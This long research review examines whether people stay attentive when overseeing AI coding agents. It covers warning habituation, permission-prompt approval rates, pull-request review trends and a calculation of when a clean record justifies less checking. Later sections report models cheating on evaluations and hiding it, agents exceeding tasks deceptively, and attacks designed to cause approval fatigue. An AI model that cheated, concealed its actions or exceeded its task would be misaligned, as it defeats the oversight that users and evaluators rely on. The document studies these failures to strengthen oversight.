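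People's eyes came to rest on a warning 9.1 times on average on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Within a day, the number of these fixations fell by about 0.25 with each repeat showing, or roughly 0.75 between the first and fourth. By the next day it had risen by 0.37, about half of what was lost. The net loss was nearly 0.4 fixations a day, which roughly matches the fall over the week. The brain scans also showed recovery between days, but by the fifth day it was no longer significant. Attention to the changing warnings fell more slowly. General tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers compared people's responses to repeated pictures with their responses to new ones in the same session.

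A person who looks less at a warning may still obey it, because they may recognise it at a glance. The second experiment therefore measured behaviour. Every weekday for three weeks, students installed and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. The researchers told them never to install an app that asked for any of four permissions, such as charging their credit card or deleting their photos, and quizzed them to make sure they knew the four. Students who reviewed too many such apps risked losing course credit. Of the 134 students who started, 102 took part for long enough to be included in the results.

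The students rejected 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission at the start and 64% after three weeks. The rate fell to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, and to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing.

Overload probably doesn't explain this decline, because the students saw fewer than five warnings a day. Rarity probably doesn't either, because 37% of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. Vance and colleagues consider another explanation, the "crying wolf" effect, in which people stop heeding a warning because nothing bad ever follows. No student was harmed by installing a forbidden app, so this effect may account for part of the decline, even among students with changing warnings. But it can't explain the 21-point gap between the groups, because neither group suffered any consequences.

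Rest helped in the field as well, although the evidence is weaker. Students were more likely to reject a forbidden app after a day or more without warnings, but the result (*z* = 1.9) passes the usual 5% threshold only because the researchers tested for an effect in one direction. In both experiments, people recovered some attention between days but not enough to stop the overall decline. A developer who comes back to her agent on Monday will therefore probably read the first few prompts more carefully than Friday's last ones, but less carefully than the first prompts she ever saw.

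### Repeated alerts in New York clinics

Ancker and colleagues tested overload and habituation against each other in ordinary medical work. They used records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York City. The clinics' software showed them almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

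Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one reminder for each additional reminder they got per visit. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year. Clinicians were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of their reminders that were repeats.

Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits in a year were just as likely to accept a reminder as their less busy colleagues. Acceptance depended instead on how many reminders arrived together and how many of them were redundant. The word "fatigue" is therefore slightly misleading here, because there was no sign that long hours mattered.

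Ancker and colleagues also looked for habituation by following six new reminders for at least six months. If people tune out what they see repeatedly, acceptance should start high and then fall. That happened with only one of the six, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, probably because more of these patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

This result may be compatible with that of Vance and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. The clinics used more than 90 kinds of reminder every year. If a new one looked like the rest, clinicians may have tuned it out from the first day, as *The Fog of Warnings* would predict. Six reminders are also too few to rule out habituation. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that their participants saw so many alerts that there may have been little room for a further decline. They also cite an earlier study of alerts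 about clinical trials, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

A more basic limit of the clinic records is that ignoring an alert is often correct. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient, perhaps because they had already considered it and decided. The researchers couldn't check which overrides were mistakes. A developer who has approved the same test command forty times also has a good reason not to study it again. The danger is that the same command can do something different if the agent has edited the script it runs.

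### One dangerous command in 1,053 coding sessions

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment directly measured whether people stop a dangerous command from a coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but the vendor didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the prompt did no harm because only its text had changed.

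Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

All three processes predict this decline. More prompts mean more habituation and more effort, and every harmless prompt is further evidence that danger is rare. The experiment can't separate the three because it didn't vary how the prompts looked or what share of them were dangerous. The decline may also partly reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor decided when to show each person the command. If it appeared after a set amount of time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would include more of those who click quickly.

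Even at the start of a session, 83% of testers approved the command, so most of the failure can't be due to earlier prompts in that session. Some testers may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their own work, and others may not have understood the command. The participants are described as "paid professional testers" in Anthropic's text but as "paid developers" in a chart caption that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, and it is unclear how many of them could easily read a shell command.

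Many testers may also have reasoned, correctly, that nothing in a study environment was worth protecting, since they had no project or customers of their own to lose. Research on rare targets suggests that having something at stake matters. Besides the work on intrinsic motivation, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduce the effect of rarity. A developer whose own database is at risk should do better than someone paid to complete a session. She also knows her project well enough to see that a command doesn't belong there.

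Other features of the experiment probably made the testers more careful than people are at work. They knew that someone was evaluating them. Every session also included a dangerous command, whereas a working developer may go weeks without encountering one, and people are more likely to miss things that appear rarely.

Anthropic also had an interest in a low number, because it supported the company's new default, the automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic designed the comparison, and its article doesn't give the wording of the commands or the number of testers behind the 17% and the 5%. Willison, who has often warned about the security of coding agents, readily accepted that constantly asking people for confirmation doesn't keep them safe. He asked for independent verification of a different claim in the article, about protection against malicious instructions hidden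 in what an agent reads.

The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a developer would save her own project, but better evidence that showing people a prompt doesn't ensure that they read it. Attackers could take advantage of this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

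### Results when danger is common

People are much better at catching requests they ought to refuse when they see many of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, seven of the 18 requests were overreaching, and people who reviewed each action individually caught about 60% of those. The participants had no software background, but the prompts described each action in plain language.

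A browser game produced similar results. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. About a third of the commands were threats. Players knew to expect threats and caught about two thirds of them. They missed threats more often towards the end of a run, though Wauters points out that they may simply have been rushing to get through a few more commands.

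In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each. Half of the requests were unsafe, and the 20 volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt refused only 45% of the unsafe ones.

| Who answered the prompts | Share of requests they should have refused | Share of those they refused |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers with an ordinary prompt | 50% | 45% |
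| People without a software background | 39% | 60% |
| Players of the browser game | About 34% | About 66% |
| Anthropic's paid testers | One request per session | 13.6% |

The bottom row fits the rare-target effect, but the tasks differ too much to use the table to measure it. Among the other three rows, the refusal rate was lowest where unsafe requests were most common, which is the opposite of what the effect predicts.

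The volunteers' low score probably has little to do with attention. They made only 12 decisions, which left little time for habituation or fatigue, and unsafe requests weren't rare, since they made up half the total. But the ordinary prompt left out information the volunteers needed. In one scenario, the user has allowed the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, and the request doesn't show that the file contains raw invoice data.

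Hossain and colleagues gave three other groups more information in the prompt. When it included the exact details of the action, people approved 43% of the unsafe requests, down from 55%. When it also showed the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's actions so far, they approved 33%. When it presented the same facts with a short statement of the combined effect, they approved 24%, although this last improvement is small enough that it could be due to chance. The better prompts took longer to answer, with the median decision time rising from 16 seconds for the ordinary prompt to 33 seconds for the one with the statement of the effect. At that rate, a developer who answers a hundred prompts a day would spend almost half an hour more on them.

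Uninformative prompts also cause damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run automatically. In 31, the prompt had given the user too little information to judge the action, for example by naming a file to run, setup.py, without showing the code inside. These reports cover only cases that ended badly, so they can't be used to estimate how often people approve harmful actions.

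### Why people reject plans but not commands

Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine some requests much more closely than others. Habituation would have this effect, since permission prompts are frequent and look alike, while plans are rare and varied.

But people may also reject more plans because more plans should be rejected. A plan contains the agent's guess about what the user wants, and that guess is often wrong. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they intervene in an agent's work. The most common answers were that the agent had misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned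 a risky or destructive command. A developer can spot a misunderstanding in a plan within seconds because she knows what she wanted, but she has to work out what a command would do before she can tell whether it is dangerous.

The contrast between the two refusal rates shows that people don't approve everything an agent proposes. They are quite willing to refuse when they can see what is wrong. However, neither rate measures whether they refused the right things.

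### Careful code review and careless approval

Developers say they adjust their attention to the risk. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Asked what makes them more careful, 76.6% named requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% named requests they didn't expect. If they behave as they say, their oversight is targeted. But these self-reports may be inaccurate. In a preliminary study with 12 people, Dissanayake and colleagues found that oversight often lapsed without the user noticing.

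Wu and colleagues surveyed current users of coding agents in August and September 2026, asking how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. They kept 203 of 583 responses after removing duplicates, bots, failed attention checks and implausibly fast answers. Half of the respondents had used agents for a year or more, and 79% used Claude Code.

Almost two thirds (64%) of the developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for access to the internet and outside services (36%), so people seem to be somewhat more careful when the stakes are obvious. Developers who were careful with code were not much different. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared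 with 67% of the others, and that difference could easily be chance.

This weakens the argument that careful review at the end makes up for quick approvals along the way. A reviewer sees the changed code, but a command can copy a password file to another computer without changing any code. But Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of what changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests to read sensitive files.

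Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful about approvals either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more casually, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The odds of often approving without close review were still 2.8 times as high among those who had heard of an incident or worrying practice, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 5.8. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more than other developers did.

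The survey doesn't establish that learning about incidents makes people careless. It took place at one point in time, so some respondents may have learned about the dangers because they had been careless. People who tick many boxes on one question may also tick many on the next. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without studying it can be sensible. Wu and colleagues didn't ask whether respondents had standing rules that already allowed some actions, so a developer who reported few careless approvals may have seen few prompts.

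They also checked whether developers who gave agents more freedom made up for it in other ways. If experienced users are moving their attention to where it matters, the developers who delegate most should be stricter about the remaining requests or use more safeguards. Wu and colleagues found neither. They compared the freedom that developers allowed in 11 kinds of work with how they handled the seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, more freedom was associated with more approval without close review, and it was not associated with significantly less in any of them. Developers who allowed more freedom were also no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access.

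## How review of finished work changes over months

If a mistake gets past the permission prompts, colleagues may still catch it when they review the pull request, before somebody decides whether to merge the change. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, a reviewer can approve the change, request changes, or comment without doing either. Each review shows the reviewer's name and the date, so independent researchers can follow the same reviewer for months, which is much harder with permission prompts.

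Many pull requests from agents get no human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 of them in popular open-source projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by AI tools, and 16% had a person involved in the review. The rate of human review depends largely on the project. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers took part in reviewing about 30% of those from agents and 31% of those from people. Studies of how reviewers change therefore cover only the minority of agent work that a person looked at.

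### 400 reviewers over seven months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tested whether reviewers become more lenient towards agents with experience, measured as the number of agent pull requests a person had reviewed. They used the same public collection as Duma and colleagues, with reviews from January to July 2025, and selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Yu and colleagues compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, and also sorted all the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience.

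| Measure | Comparison | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve the change | Halves | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that approve the change | First and last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that request changes | First and last tenth | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | First and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of such comments, per review | First and last tenth | 18.6 | 13.5 |
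| Median delay from opening to review | Halves | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The approval rates are low because most reviews end in comments without a verdict. Approvals rose, comments fell by 22%, and people took more than three times as long to start reviewing a pull request.

The rise of 6.7 percentage points between halves is more reliable than the 14.5-point rise between tenths, because it comes from comparing each reviewer's later reviews with their own earlier ones. Yu and colleagues don't make clear how they formed the ten groups. If they grouped reviews by their place in each person's sequence (5th, 50th and so on), the last group would come mostly from the 52 people who wrote 50 or more reviews, who may have been more generous from the start.

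Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% didn't change. These individual results are unreliable because the typical reviewer wrote 17 reviews, so one extra approval in either half of them moves that half's approval rate by about 12 percentage points. The average change across 400 people is much more reliable and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Calendar time, size, several agents and human-written code

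Approvals could have risen for reasons unrelated to reviewers' experience. If agents had improved for everyone at once, for example, approval would depend on the date, not on how many reviews a person had done. Yu and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model for each of 343 reviewers, using both the date and the person's review count to predict approval. Approval rose with the review count for 65% of reviewers, but with the date for only 46%. This makes a change that affected all reviewers at the same time less likely. But each person's review count rises with the date, and 17 reviews are too few to separate the two effects reliably. The model also can't distinguish reviewers' experience from improvements that come with using an agent. After three months, a project's members may have written better instructions for the agent, so its reviewers would see better code as they gained experience.

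The median number of changed lines stayed flat, so smaller changes probably don't explain why reviewers approved more. But the changes may still have become easier to review, since Yu and colleagues measured difficulty only by line count, and a fifty-line correction to the documentation is much easier to approve than fifty lines of login code.

Yu and colleagues looked at 108 people who had reviewed work by at least two agents to find out whether a single improving product could explain the rise. Where a person had reviewed an agent at least five times, approvals rose by an average of 9.8 points for GitHub Copilot, 9.4 for OpenAI's Codex and 8.7 for Devin, an agent made by Cognition. These similar rises suggest that the cause wasn't one agent getting better, but they would also appear if all the agents got better. Yu and colleagues point out that the four main agents all received updates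 during 2025, and warn that this check rests on too little data. Among all 400 reviewers, the rise is clear only for Copilot (9.1 points). The increases for Devin (3.8) and Codex (1.8) could be due to chance, and approvals of Cursor's work fell slightly. OpenAI released Codex only in May 2025, so its reviewers had less than three months to change.

The most informative check compared agents' pull requests with those written by people in the same projects. The share of reviews that were approvals rose from 30.7% in January 2025 to 41.7% in July for agents' pull requests, but fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June for human-written ones. General leniency would have raised both rates, so it is an unlikely explanation for the rise, although Yu and colleagues had too little data to follow individual reviewers across both kinds of work.

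This comparison still can't show whether the agents deserved the extra approvals. Their code may have improved, and the mix of work may also have shifted. If developers handed more of their simple changes to agents, the agents' pull requests would become easier to approve, and the ones people still wrote themselves would become harder to approve. Both approval rates would then move as they did, even if reviewers' standards stayed the same.

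### Justified trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the pattern. Reviewers may have learned that agent code is usually good and rightly approve more of it. They may have a growing backlog, so they get to each pull request later and eventually approve it with little scrutiny. Or they may have become habituated, looking less closely after many uneventful reviews. Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. They argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect the code as thoroughly as before.

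A review comment records a problem that the reviewer decided to raise, so the number of comments doesn't measure how closely she read. If the code gets better, she has less to write about even if she studies every line.

The fall in comments may also mostly reflect the rise in approvals. Between the first and last tenth, the share of reviews that were not approvals fell from 72.1% to 57.6%, a relative drop of 20%. If approvals contained no comments on specific lines and other reviews contained as many as before, comments per review would also fall by 20%, close to the measured 22%. Some approvals do contain comments, so the calculation is approximate, but it shows that the extra approvals, whatever caused them, could account for nearly all of the decline. That would also explain why the same people changed on both measures.

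Comments are a particularly poor measure of scrutiny when the author is an agent. Duma and colleagues found that about 28% of human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. Their remaining category mixes detailed criticism with remarks like "thanks". If an experienced reviewer replaced five separate objections with one instruction to the agent, the lower comment count would look like less effort.

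A growing backlog explains the longer delay better than habituation does, since someone who approves by reflex could do so quickly. However, the delay includes the time before the reviewer opened the pull request, and nobody recorded how long people spent reading. Yu and colleagues also found no clear link between delay and approval. They acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality over time, and that approving more of the agents' work would be rational if the agents had improved. Their data show that reviewers' behaviour changed, but give little reason to attribute the change to habituation rather than justified trust.

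Company records provide stronger evidence that rising workload reduces review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

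The typical reviewer, however, still wrote about three commented reviews a month, while the number of approvals without comment doubled. People seem to have kept doing the same amount of careful reviewing and approved the additional work with a click. A reviewer like this would look increasingly careless in Yu and colleagues' data because her comments per review would fall, even though she did as much careful reviewing as before. The code she approved without comment would still have had less scrutiny.

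He and colleagues also found no sign that reviewers were easier on AI-written code. They compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. Pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The labelled changes may have been more complex in ways that size doesn't capture. Still, if reviewers had become habituated to agents in particular, one would expect fewer comments and faster merging.

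A similar decline appears in open-source AI projects. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compared code review at 224 organisations in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, with review up to June 2026. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the 2024 rate on pull requests with traces of AI use and to 46% on those without, though about 80% of those without still got a human review.

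Growth in the amount of code could explain most of this decline. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code than in early 2024. If the total number of comments had stayed the same, that growth would have reduced the rate per line to about 35% of its early-2024 level. Comments fell almost as steeply on code without traces of AI, which again suggests that reviewers were not reacting specifically to agents. However, that code is not all purely human work, because many developers leave no trace when they use AI.

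There is less evidence that reviewers' trust is justified. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) divided each Python project's period of agent use into four equal parts, with data up to November 2025. The share of merged agent pull requests that introduced a bug fell between the second part and the third. This suggests that agents' work became somewhat more reliable as projects got used to it, which would justify approving more of it. But bugs in later changes had less time to be found, and because the study counted bugs only in merged changes, stricter review would also have lowered the share. The number of comments and the time to merge hardly changed over the four parts.

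### 95 engineers surveyed before agents were widespread

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers about their work in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 answered both times. Most used GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT to suggest code or answer questions. Claude Code came out between the two surveys and Codex after the second, so the results are about people supervising suggestions, before it was common to give AI whole tasks.

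The engineers rated how AI changed the time they spent on six activities, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more), with 3 meaning no change. Vella and Blincoe averaged the ratings for designing, writing and restructuring code into a creation score, and those for reviewing, testing and debugging into a verification score. Among the 88 people with complete answers, the verification score was higher than the creation score by 0.26 points at first and 0.53 points later, a larger increase than chance would readily explain.

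The shift was modest, and no single activity changed reliably on its own. The average score for reviewing rose from 2.93 to 3.16, so the average engineer went from reporting slightly less of it to slightly more. The score for testing rose from 2.52 to 2.77, so people still thought AI saved them time on it, but less than before. The score for writing code fell from 2.10 to 1.92.

These averages include engineers whose ratings moved in opposite directions. Between the two surveys, 40% of the engineers raised their rating for time spent reviewing and 23% lowered it. Experience with the tools had apparently reassured one engineer, who recalled "using the tools a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking" six months earlier. Another had apparently grown more worried with experience, and now spent more time asking whether the code was correct, secure and easy to maintain.

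Spending more time on verification doesn't necessarily make it better. If AI doubles the amount of code and an engineer spends 20% longer reviewing, each line gets less attention than before. Also, 82% of participants were using a different combination of tools by the second survey, and there was no comparison group because everyone in the study used AI.

The company data from He and colleagues are the closest later equivalent, because they follow the same developers well into the period of agents. However, they record what people did, not what they thought. Later sources on what developers think don't follow the same people over time. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes practitioners' concern about a growing imbalance between the effort of generating contributions and that of reviewing them. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects practitioners' online comments and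 includes both reactions that Vella and Blincoe heard. Some commenters are permanently suspicious of AI code, while another complains that "seniors are rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". Records of behaviour give the suspicion some support. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

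Approval rates can rise even when reviewers are suspicious. A reviewer with forty pull requests waiting may find each one hard to judge and approve it anyway.

### Review effort and later defects

Lighter review matters most if it lets more defects through. Research gave reason to expect this before agents existed. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues in which participation in code review predicted how many defects appeared after release.

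In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for defects in merged agent pull requests from the first seven months of 2025. They searched for later pull requests that touched the same files, and used a language model, checked against human judgements, to decide whether each one fixed a fault in the earlier change. Of the 4,505 agent pull requests they could follow for 30 days, 4.5% needed such a fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' work as for people's.

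Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found instead that agents introduced bugs about as often as people did, or slightly less often. They searched for changes with words like "fix" or "crash" in their descriptions and traced the repaired lines back to whoever last edited them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' result is more convincing because they checked whether each fix concerned the original change.

Their finding also weakly suggests that the reviewers' growing trust was misplaced. Yu and colleagues studied the same public collection over largely the same months, and by June 2025 their reviewers were approving agents' work about ten points more readily than people's. If both results hold, reviewers had come to favour agents' work even though it needed repair more often. The evidence is weak because the difference in repairs was small in absolute terms (3.7% against 2.3% over the months both studies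 covered), and neither study shows whether the reviewers who became more lenient were the ones who let the faults through.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues tested whether agent pull requests with less review needed more fixes. Across all projects, the ones that later needed a fix had received slightly fewer review comments and verdicts and spent slightly less time in review. But among pull requests in the same project that changed the same number of files, one with ten times as much review activity had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, and time in review made no reliable difference.

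This doesn't mean that review causes defects, because difficult changes attract more discussion and are also more likely to break something. The pull requests that needed the most rounds of work before merging were the most likely to need more afterwards. To find out how many defects review prevents, researchers would have to vary the amount of review on comparable changes rather than only observe what reviewers choose to do.

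Human review became much lighter within a year at the company in He and colleagues' study, which came close to a natural test of reviewing less. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. On these measures, reviewing less did no obvious harm.

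But these defect measures are coarse. Reversals make up a smaller share of output when output grows quickly, and many faults take longer than two weeks to surface or never lead anyone to undo a change. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests overall, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. The company had also extended automated review from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, and the automated reviewers may have caught faults that people no longer looked for. If so, the flat defect measures are weak evidence of what would happen if people reviewed less and nothing took their place.

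## When a good record justifies checking less

Reviewers who approve more of an agent's code after months of reviewing it may have learned that the code is good. Checking an agent that almost never goes wrong wastes time the overseer could spend on riskier work. But a clean record justifies checking less only if it is long enough, covers the kind of action that would be checked less, and was kept by someone who would have noticed a failure.

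### Overtrust, distrust and trust that is too general

Much of the theory of trust in machines comes from research on aircraft, ships and factories. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) brings this theory together and defines trust as the attitude that an agent, meaning either a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is what the person actually does. For example, a developer close to a deadline may rely on an agent she doesn't trust by approving everything it produces.

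Overtrust is trust that exceeds what a system can do. It can lead to misuse, which means relying on automation inappropriately. Lee and See take the term "misuse" from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of what a system can do, and it can lead to disuse. For instance, some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

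A person can have the right amount of trust overall and still put it in the wrong places. Suppose four fifths of an agent's work is tests and the rest is database migrations, which change how a program stores its data. If the agent gets 99% of the tests right but only 80% of the migrations, a developer who expects it to be right 95% of the time is correct on average, but she will check the tests too much and the migrations too little. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacks functional specificity, meaning that it doesn't vary with what the system is doing. Trust can also lack temporal specificity, meaning that it doesn't change as the system changes over time. For experience to produce targeted oversight, it has to make trust more specific rather than just raise it overall.

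Lee and See also describe three grounds for trust: how a system has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several of these grounds, but it can collapse easily when it rests on only one. Many people who use agents have little to go on besides past performance. Almost half of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed described partial or no understanding of what their agents do, although 73.0% of respondents to the later survey believed they understood fully.

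### How many clean actions are enough

A short calculation shows how a record of past performance should affect checking. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's next action is harmful, *s* the chance that an inspection would catch the harm, *L* the loss if the harmful action goes through, and *c* the cost of looking. On average, an inspection saves *p* × *s* × *L*. The overseer should therefore inspect when

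*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*.

She can measure *c* with a watch and make a reasonable guess at *L*, but she has to estimate *p* from the record. Suppose that before she has seen the agent do anything, she considers every possible rate of harm between 0 and 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the true rate is *θ*, the chance of seeing *n* clean actions in a row is (1 − *θ*)ⁿ. She weights each possible rate by that chance, so the high rates soon stop mattering. Her new estimate is the weighted average:

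*p* = ∫*θ*(1 − *θ*)ⁿ d*θ* ÷ ∫(1 − *θ*)ⁿ d*θ* = 1/(*n* + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

The estimate starts at 1/2, falls to 1/12 after ten clean actions and reaches 1/100 after 98. Substituting it into the rule shows that inspection is worthwhile as long as *n* is below *sL*/*c* − 2.

Now suppose that an inspection takes half a minute and catches 80% of harmful actions. The answer depends heavily on how bad a mistake would be:

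| Loss from one harmful action | Chance of harm below which checking stops paying | Clean actions needed | Time spent inspecting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1 in 96 | 94 | 47 minutes |
| 6,000 minutes | 1 in 9,600 | 9,598 | 80 hours |

A developer can collect 94 clean test runs in a week and then stop checking them. But those runs are poor evidence about deletions, because the agent may be much worse at deciding what to delete than at running tests. If a wrong deletion would take a hundred hours to repair, she would need about 9,600 clean deletions before she stopped checking them.

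Hardly anyone will ever have a record of 9,600 irreversible calls. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls on its public API appear irreversible. If a developer's own agent has the same share, it would have to make 1.2 million calls to reach 9,600 irreversible ones, which would take nearly five years at 1,000 calls per working day. A record on severe actions is therefore rarely long enough to justify trusting an agent with them, and a good record on routine actions doesn't justify it either.

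Reducing the loss is usually easier. If a backup cuts the damage from a mistaken deletion from a hundred hours to one, the number of clean deletions she needs falls from 9,598 to 94. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees relied on backups and on Git, which stores earlier versions of code, to limit the damage, but still preferred to do justified deletions by hand.

One could object that the uniform prior is far too pessimistic, because it gives the agent's first action an even chance of being harmful. A developer who instead starts as though she had already seen 98 clean actions expects one action in a hundred to be harmful. For the one-hour mistake, inspecting even the first action would save her an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × 60 = 0.48 minutes, slightly less than the inspection takes. For the hundred-hour mistake, she still needs about 9,500 clean actions before she can stop inspecting,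 so her initial optimism makes almost no difference when the possible mistake is this large. She could shorten the wait by using other people's records as well as her own, but only if they gave the same agent similar work.

### Failures that never enter the record

The calculation assumes that every action that looked clean was clean. An overseer who catches 80% of harmful actions misses one in five, so her record is weaker evidence than it appears. If the true rate of harm is *θ*, an inspected action looks clean with probability 1 − *sθ*, and for records of this length her estimate becomes about 1/(*s*(*n* + 2)). When she uses this estimate in the rule, *s* cancels out, and inspection is worthwhile until *n* reaches *L*/*c* − 2. For the one-hour mistake, this raises the threshold from 94 to 118.

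The correction matters much more for a careless overseer. The paid testers in Anthropic's August experiment refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. For an overseer with that catch rate, the uncorrected formula gives a stopping point of about 14 clean actions, because her inspections achieve so little. The corrected formula still gives 118, because she also learns very little about the agent from inspections that rarely catch anything. Someone who has been clicking through prompts therefore can't use the lack of visible trouble as a reason to check less.

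The correction also assumes that she has some chance of catching each kind of harm. If there is a kind she would never notice, she can't learn anything about it from clean actions, however many she sees.

A record can seem much cleaner when people check it less closely. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. When the prompt contained no warning against cheating, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved it, for example because the model had found a published solution online. Cheating on a test is less serious than deleting a database, but anyone who checked only the results would have wrongly recorded these attempts as genuine successes. Earlier audits cited in the paper found cheating in only 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. Closer inspection may not explain the whole gap, because those audits examined different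 runs and the 0.3% is a share of all logs rather than of successes.

The same problem affects professional evaluators. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has instead exploited the task or its environment. Asking the model whether it cheated is little help. According to the news site CyberScoop, models in these tests failed to acknowledge that they were cheating, and when users challenged them, they said less than half the time that the cheating was wrong.

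Some agents go further and hide what they have done. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and acted deceptively. Since the list contains only cases that came to light, it can't show how often such behaviour goes undetected. Many practitioners seem aware of the problem, as 62.6% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed.

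### What happens after checking stops

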